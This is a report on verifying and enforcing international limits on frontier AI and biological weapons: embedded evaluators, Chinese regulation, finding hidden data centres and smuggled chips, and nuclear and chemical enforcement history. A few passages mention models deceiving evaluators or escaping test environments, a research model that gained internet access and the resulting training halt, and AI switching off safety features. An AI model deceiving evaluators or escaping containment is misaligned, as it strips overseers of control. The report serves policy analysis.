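Inspectors need to talk to people as well as examine records, because even a perfect record of every calculation would not show whether managers had ignored a worrying test result. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection among its methods of verification and warns that developers' self-reports don't replace outside checks.

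Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide its own evidence. Three are technical: network taps, power meters or similar sensors, and records from the chips. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. As AI does more of the research itself, a secret project will probably need fewer people, so inspectors shouldn't rely too heavily on whistleblowers.

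In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI developer let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Examining training matters because a company may already be using a model internally by the time outsiders normally test it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not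 a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started doing this with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three levels do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

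An early result shows the value and limits of this arrangement. In November, METR was able to publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR described in general terms what was missing, which is much better than nothing, but readers still can't check its reasoning. Anthropic's concern is legitimate, since rivals would want to know the details of how it uses AI to speed up research.

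The evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open. A law could fix some of this, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five elements that AI safety legislation should have.

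Giving foreign inspectors the same access would be much harder. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, an American non-profit that it chose itself. The draft superintelligence treaty would place Chinese inspectors at American sites, where they would probably see more of a company's secrets than METR does.

### How China's rules differ

China gives its officials more legal power over developers but has no equivalent of METR's role at Anthropic. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Some companies must pass a security assessment or file information with the authorities before launch, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms. No rule gives an independent evaluator ongoing access while a company is training a model.

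A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research might therefore avoid these checks. Zhao also notes that publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service. A newer Chinese safety framework does cover models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. It also recommends that developers check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance.

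China has no single agency for AI safety. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* describes oversight as divided among the internet regulator, several ministries and other agencies, some of which lack technical skills. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that can't force companies to show them anything. The government has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

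In the United States, METR's staff have the skills to evaluate models, but they have access only because Anthropic lets them in. Chinese regulators can compel companies to cooperate, but they have no evaluators who follow a model through training. An international inspectorate would need both the expertise and a legal right of entry, so it would have to ask the United States for the right of entry and China for the expertise.

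China also has reason to be suspicious of Amodei's plan, which combines slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on selling advanced chips to China. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that neither includes any means of verification. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the talks to start preparing verification methods.

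## Finding undeclared laboratories and computing clusters

Inspectors can count chips and check freezer inventories only at sites they know about. At a declared site, they have an address, a right to enter and a list to check. Anyone looking for an undeclared site has to search a whole country, often without its government's cooperation. A search that finds nothing also can't prove that no undeclared site exists.

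*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including the draft superintelligence treaty. The proposals focus mostly on monitoring declared chips, and less on controlling where new chips go or finding undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as training needs less computing power. If it does, inspectors will monitor only what owners choose to show them, as has already happened on a very large scale in biology.

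### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Within two years its leaders had approved a new organisation, Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to develop vaccines and other medicines for civilians. It did make some, but its main job was to develop germ weapons for the army, which also had its own laboratories. Biopreparat ran the VECTOR and Obolensk institutes and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have made anthrax by the tonne in wartime. According to Ken Alibek, it employed about 30,000 people.

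The civilian cover was hard to see through because much of the science had both civilian and military uses. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how Soviet scientists made harmless vaccine strains of anthrax resistant to antibiotics, so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same resistance in a harmful strain would make a weapon more dangerous. American analysts suspected several sites from satellite photographs by the mid-1970s, but the photographs could not show what people were doing indoors.

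In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone at a military anthrax plant had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without a replacement. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and nobody can settle the number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

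Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, the state news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying". According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the article argued that anthrax was endemic in the area and that the Americans were using a natural outbreak to stir up the arms race. American intelligence analysts rejected the Soviet explanation, but The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that some scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, were inclined to accept it. In April 1988, Soviet officials toured American institutions with autopsy records and photographs to support the contaminated meat explanation.

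Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden later showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 to find out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

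The study that traced the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to a military facility appeared fifteen years later, after President Boris Yeltsin had already blamed the military. The team relied mainly on interviews, maps and weather records, so investigators allowed into the city in 1979 could probably have reached the same conclusion within months.

Even a correct explanation of the outbreak would have exposed only one military site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the civilian network after defecting to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected, and they used his account to press for the visits of January 1991. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and provided much of the remaining detail.

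Biopreparat stayed secret for about fifteen years despite having 30,000 employees. The same secret police watched all of them, few could travel abroad, and many knew only their own part of the work, so their chances of exposing it were not independent. If they had been, and each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year, the secret would almost certainly not have lasted one year.

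### A small programme in South Africa

South Africa was also a member of the convention when its apartheid government started Project Coast in 1981. The project probably never employed more than a few hundred people. The army ran it through front companies, including Roodeplaat Research Laboratories near Pretoria, which also did ordinary commercial research. Its scientists worked on poisons and germs for killing individual opponents of the government. They needed only small quantities, so they didn't need a large factory.

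Project Coast had no accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. American and British diplomats had raised the programme with the South African government by 1994, but most of what the public knows came out by luck. In January 1997, police arrested its head, the cardiologist Wouter Basson, on suspicion of selling ecstasy, and then found trunks full of the programme's documents. Public hearings followed in 1998. The Soviet programme was large because it was preparing for a great-power war. A government or group with smaller aims would need a much smaller site, so inspectors looking for something on the scale of Biopreparat could easily miss a laboratory like Roodeplaat.

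### Signs of a large computing cluster

The biggest AI data centres are much easier to find than either of these programmes. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its researchers had used mostly public sources to locate 46% (range 30% to 79%) of the world's AI computing power by 3 December 2026.

Analysts looking for data centres usually begin with a news story, a company announcement or a building permit. They then check satellite images for the cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that its power and roughly how many chips it holds. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210 megawatts,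 which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Satellite images can also be used to check what owners announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company statements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found discrepancies. But the images can't show which chips are inside the buildings or who is using them.

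Electricity records could help investigators find an undeclared computing cluster, because a data centre draws a large, steady load day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories do too, so the records alone may not identify a data centre. Investigators also need the power company's cooperation to get them. A large site needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it, and foreign intelligence agencies can look for messages about it.

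All these signs get weaker as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten give these estimates, with size in H100 chips or their equivalent:

| Size of cluster | Power | Visible cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 known data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
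| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Ordinary chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

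Satellites could miss a large amount of computing power. Even 10,000 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's limit on training within days. On these estimates, satellites could make a secret frontier project risky, but governments could not rely on them to rule one out.

Training can also be spread over several sites, so that each uses less power, needs less cooling and employs fewer people. The owner then has more sites to protect, and finding one may lead investigators to the others, but this only partly makes up for the weaker signs. If investigators had a 90% chance of finding one large site but only a 5% chance of finding each of ten small ones, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

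Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. An owner who divides 10,000 chips among ten buildings still has to get all 10,000, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. If a treaty body could follow every new chip from the factory, it would only have to search for chips sold before the treaty began. Many have already been sold. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though nobody has evidence that these chips are together in one place or that most of their owners are hiding them.

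### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the extent of smuggling since then shows how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

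The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and news stories as having left legal trade, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each seems to sell. The calculations gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement lends the estimate some support, but both rely on evidence from some of the same shipments. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's middle guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%.

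CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is close, at 169,000, although Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Court cases show that sales records can miss smuggled chips. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes charges against the owner of a California computer company, who was arrested in October. Prosecutors allege that false documents named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the chips needed no export licence. In one alleged shipment, the paperwork listed Kuala Lumpur as the destination for 27 servers that went on to China. The manufacturer's records would have shown a legal sale to a permitted country.

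Investigators can sometimes find discrepancies by comparing two sets of records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods in transit.

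Most smuggled chips are probably not in secret clusters. Selling them is legal inside China, and many buyers seem to be ordinary companies. If China joined a treaty, its officials might also help find the chips. But 660,000 H100s would be enough for six clusters of 100,000, so a body that trusted today's sales records could miss a major project.

### Combining several methods

Since every method misses things, an inspectorate would use several. Suppose a country has a secret cluster, and that chip records, satellite images, power records, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing it in a given year. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them miss it that year is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 83%.

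Now suppose that analysts order satellite images and request power and sales records only after a tip from one informant. If the informant stays silent, nobody looks, and the chance of detection stays near 30% however many methods the inspectorate has. Real searches fall somewhere between these two cases. Epoch AI usually orders images of a place because a news story or permit has mentioned it, so its images often confirm a site it already suspected. To get closer to 83%, an inspectorate would have to run some searches without waiting for tips, for example by checking images of whole regions.

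The chance of discovery also depends on how long searchers have. If the risk is constant throughout the year, an 83% chance of discovery in a year is only about 14% in a month, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a very large training run in a month. Searchers have a better chance of finding the cluster during the many months when its owner is buying chips and building the site.

### Searching for laboratories

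Biology has no equivalent of the AI chip to track. A high-containment laboratory doesn't need megawatts of power, and from above it can look like any other part of a hospital or university. An unusual outbreak may expose one. At Sverdlovsk, the many cases of inhaled anthrax should have raised suspicion, because people who catch anthrax naturally nearly always get it through the skin. But outbreaks expose a laboratory only after people have fallen ill, and they will never expose one that works safely.

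An international body would therefore have to rely mostly on insiders to find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers report privately, and only about violations, so that exposing a violation doesn't require publishing a company's or a government's secrets. The body could receive such reports directly, and member states could promise whistleblowers asylum, as they would under the draft AI treaty. Pasechnik had to wait for a trip abroad and then find a government to take him in. A safe channel would help people in that position, but not employees who don't know what their work is for. It would also help less in a small programme like Project Coast, whose leaders could choose everyone who knew its purpose.

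National technical means can be used without permission from the country under suspicion. They are much better suited to finding large AI sites than laboratories. The governments that own them decide what to share and may withhold the best evidence to protect a source, so other governments are asked to take an accusation on trust. For computing clusters, commercial satellite images partly solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 per square kilometre, which would put one set of images of a country the size of France at about $8 million. Sharper images cost much more, and somebody would still have to examine them all.

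### Missed sites and false accusations

Even with good images, analysts can miss a computing cluster or overestimate its power. Epoch AI says that some standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. They noticed the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of its size. A smaller error could have led them to accuse an honest owner of under-reporting.

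Missing chips can be just as ambiguous. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI included the case in its smuggling estimate but allowed that possibly none of those chips had gone to China.

A false accusation can also make people doubt a true one. In 1981 the United States accused communist forces in Asia of spraying poisons known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, and the charge was widely discredited. The US government was right about Sverdlovsk, but the yellow rain charge gave sceptics a good reason to doubt it.

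The most damaging example came in February 2003, when the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had germ laboratories on trucks. Powell cited four sources. Nearly all the information came from one of them, an Iraqi in Germany with the code name Curveball, and American military intelligence had already labelled another a fabricator. Days after the speech, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found a wall where the trucks were supposed to drive through, but the invasion began the following month. Curveball, who later admitted inventing the story, had been seeking asylum when he first told it. Protection that encourages real whistleblowers can also reward false ones, so an inspectorate would need to test their claims.

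## Responding to a violation

An inspectorate with good evidence of cheating still has to get somebody to act on it. In the nuclear system this can take five steps:

1. The IAEA asks a country to explain something odd, such as uranium particles at a site it never declared.
2. If the explanation is poor, the agency asks to visit the place in question.
3. If the country refuses, the agency's 35-nation board can vote that it is breaking its safeguards agreement.
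4. The board reports the country to the UN Security Council.
5. The Council decides on penalties, or governments impose their own.

The agency can do little more than cut off its technical help and suspend a country's rights as a member. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA and the OPCW rely on the Security Council and individual governments for anything stronger. A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Each of the five steps has failed at least once.

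### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea accepted safeguards in April 1992 and declared its plutonium a month later. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon noticed that the declared plutonium did not match the waste from producing it, which suggested the country had made more than it admitted. They asked to see two sites that seemed to hold more of the waste, but North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too.

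On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none to call on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The response was faster than in later cases, but the resolution imposed no penalty.

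In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that prevented inspectors from working out whether it had taken plutonium from earlier fuel. On 10 June the IAEA board suspended most of the agency's technical help to North Korea, which resigned from the agency three days later.

Bargaining achieved more. In October 1994 the United States promised to arrange new power reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its existing ones, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for the next eight years to check the freeze. The deal collapsed after American officials announced in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The IAEA twice asked North Korea about the programme and got no reply. In December North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and the next month it left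 the treaty. The IAEA's board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which expressed "concern" in April 2003. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 but have had no access since 2009. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, put the country's arsenal at a few dozen warheads, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that the country has also extended its original enrichment plant.

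Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea's declaration within months of their first visit, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the country leave with three months' notice. A country's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so a government can acquire equipment and expertise as a member and then withdraw. An AI agreement would have the same gap unless states agreed in advance what would happen to a departing member's chips.

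### Iran and the missing uranium

The IAEA spent years asking Iran about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance, citing its failure to cooperate fully since 2019. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

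Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) quotes Grossi as "vigorously" rejecting this and saying that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action. A campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to plan, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. But the timing will make other governments more nervous about telling inspectors where their most valuable sites are.

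By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the unbombed sites. An agreement signed in Cairo that September was supposed to set out procedures for all of Iran's declared sites, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the board passed another critical resolution. A new war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026.

The board needed a second vote to report Iran to the Security Council and did not hold it until 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the resolution passed 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can both veto Council resolutions, voted against it. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility".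 When the Council met on 27 October to hear from Grossi, Russia and China opposed the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes.

By late November 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors could visit only one declared site in Iran, the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports the agency's statement of 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which by the IAEA's measure would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes more than 200 kg of it is at one site but cannot verify this.

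Iran says the attacks have made the bombed sites unsafe to inspect, and its president has offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* quotes the United States, Britain, France and Germany as replying that no technical obstacle remains. The governments that bombed Iran now know less about its uranium than they did before the attacks.

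An earlier referral had more effect. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. All five permanent members had been willing to put pressure on Iran in 2006, and by 2015 they could offer to ease it. The United States left the deal in 2018.

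The deal also contained a way around the veto, called "snapback". If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. No country could veto the sanctions' return, because it did not require a vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, but Russia and China say the move was invalid and the sanctions have expired. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries rejected eight candidates for the expert panel that was to monitor the sanctions, then vetoed an extension of its mandate. The sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work. Russia had already used its veto in 2024 to end a similar panel on North Korea.

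An automatic penalty can avoid a veto on the decision to impose it, but governments still have to carry it out. The same would be true of any AI agreement that relied on automatic triggers.

### Syria loses its vote

In August 2013 a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. To avoid them, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that investigators later concluded that the government had hidden parts of its programme and repeatedly obstructed inspections.

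The OPCW's investigators also found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, four years after Syria joined. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked stronger measures at the Security Council. The suspension had no visible effect on Assad, who stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

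Syria's new government let OPCW inspectors set up a permanent presence, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that the inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the old government had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW suspects about 100 more. Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July. In August it destroyed 42 munitions, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

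Syria gave up a large part of its chemical arsenal under threat of force, and a change of government gave inspectors access to the rest. The formal penalty achieved neither of these results, although it put on record that Syria had used banned weapons. Other OPCW members have also declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, but in October 2026 Britain was still accusing Russia of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

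### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no board to decide whether a country has violated it, so a complaint goes almost straight to the Security Council. Russia is the only country that has ever asked the Council to investigate under the convention. In September 2022 it took its accusations against the United States and Ukraine to the convention's consultation procedure, and then it asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry.

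On 2 November only Russia and China voted to create the proposed commission, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find the Russian evidence convincing. The commission would have consisted of the Council's members, including the accuser and the accused. It would have reported to the convention's review conference, which was due to open less than four weeks after the vote.

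The Council had good reason to reject this plan, but the vote did not settle whether the accusation was true. The convention doesn't say how an investigation should work, so Russia could design one to suit itself, and its opponents could dismiss the whole idea. A standing inspectorate might have visited the laboratories and published what it saw. Russia would probably have rejected a finding against it, but other countries would have had better evidence than speeches. A well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members, or a close ally, could fail in the same way.

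### Comparing the penalties

A body for AI or biology could threaten violators with five main penalties:

| Penalty | Who would impose it | Record so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of voting rights | The body's members | No visible effect on Assad | Costs a determined government very little |
| Sanctions | The Security Council or groups of states | Helped produce the 2015 Iran deal; came after North Korea's first bomb test | Vetoes, delay and evasion |
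| Cutting off supplies | States that make the goods | Limits on chip sales to China since 2022, with extensive smuggling | Leaves existing stocks in place |
| Withdrawing a licence | Usually a national regulator | Works quickly inside one country | Needs a government willing to enforce it |
| Force | One or more states | The threat worked partly in Syria; strikes on Iran ended most inspections | War, and little use against a nuclear power |

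An international licence depends on the national government to enforce it. The WHO's committee could refuse to approve another smallpox experiment at VECTOR, for example, but if the Russian government wanted the work to continue, the WHO could not stop it. If the WHO withheld approval, other countries would still know that something was wrong, and scientific journals and foreign partners might then refuse to work with the institute.

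All these penalties work better against a state that wants something from other states. Iran wanted to sell oil in 2015, and Syria's new government wants normal relations with the West. North Korea had already lost most of its foreign trade, so it had less to lose from further isolation.

### Cutting off chips and laboratory supplies

Brundage argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. If a few governments agreed to stop deliveries to a violator, it could not buy comparable chips in large numbers anywhere else.

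A ban on selling fermenters, growth medium and laboratory animals to a country that broke the rules would hurt patients long before it stopped a weapons programme, because many companies sell these goods and hospitals and food producers need them too. A capable government could also make its own growth medium and DNA.

A ban on chip sales would therefore be the stronger sanction, but only against a country that still had to build up its computing power. A country that already had 100,000 H100s when the ban began could, at the speed assumed earlier, repeat Grok 4's training run in just under five months without new chips. The ban would matter more over several years, as the country's chips failed and its rivals bought better ones. It would not affect models the country had already trained.

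A government also can't threaten to impose a penalty that is already in place. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a full ban would be a weaker punishment if China broke a future treaty. The United States could offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance and threaten to restore them. But the existing limits have given China a strong reason to develop its own chips, and the threat weakens as it succeeds. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech industries need.

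The United States would be even harder to punish, since American companies design most of the chips and the other suppliers depend on American protection. So the claim that rules on AI are easier to enforce than rules on biology holds for a country that starts with few chips, but is much weaker for the United States and China, whose compliance matters most.

### Threats of force

Some people think states should be ready to attack a dangerous AI project, and the draft superintelligence treaty has an article on action against violators. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They might begin with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every country expected this, none would have much reason to attempt such dominance. The largest data centres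 are easier to hit than an underground enrichment plant.

A country that expects an attack on its data centres may hurry to finish its work first, or spread its chips over many small sites where inspectors can't find them. It may also stop declaring sites, because an attacker could use the list to choose targets. The attackers could be wrong about what a data centre is computing, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Bombing the building would also not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

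These risks are greatest between nuclear powers. In 1994 the US government considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war that could devastate South Korea, even though North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear bomb. A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war, so each might doubt that the other would attack. That doubt would weaken deterrence, and trying to make the threat more believable would add to the danger.

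Threats of force sometimes help, as they did in Syria, where the target was weak and Russia helped arrange a way out. Iran's case shows the risk of relying on them. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, but the country was still bombed. Credible inspectors can establish the facts, but their findings don't oblige governments to settle the matter peacefully.

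### Can anyone act in time?

A response is useful only if it comes before the violator has finished. Here are some times for comparison:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| One bacterium, dividing every half hour, has a million descendants | 10 hours |
| 10,000 H100s reach the draft treaty's training limit | 3 days |
| Chemical inspectors must get inside a suspected site after landing | 4.5 days |
| A country makes bomb parts from pure compounds of highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks |
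| Snapback restores UN sanctions | 30 days |
| The Security Council responds to the finding on North Korea in 1993 | 40 days |
| The IAEA board refers Iran after finding it in breach | 15 months |

The draft treaty sets its limit on training computation very low, which gives others time to respond before a violator becomes dangerous. In 40 days, 10,000 H100s could do about fourteen times the computation the limit allows, but they would need four years to match the training of Grok 4. Better training methods will shorten that time, and a country with 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of it. A single flask of bacteria is also far from a working weapon, but it may be enough to start an epidemic if the microbe spreads easily.

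Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to keep the country's breakout time at about a year, so that diplomats would have time to act. Brundage thinks some important changes to an AI system, such as switching off a safety feature that was slowing automated research, might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. The most dangerous work might instead take months, and he says nobody knows yet.

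If some violations become dangerous before a board could meet, member states would have to let inspectors suspend work before the case is reviewed. The facility's owner could then appeal, and the body could pay compensation if the suspension was wrong. Governments are more likely to accept a short suspension than a permanent shutdown, but they would still have to let foreigners stop work on their own territory.

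### Stopping AI work at home

In 2026 a government and a company each showed that they could stop AI work quickly. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. A June executive order had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

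After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the system works as described, most of the delay in stopping a job would come from deciding to stop it.

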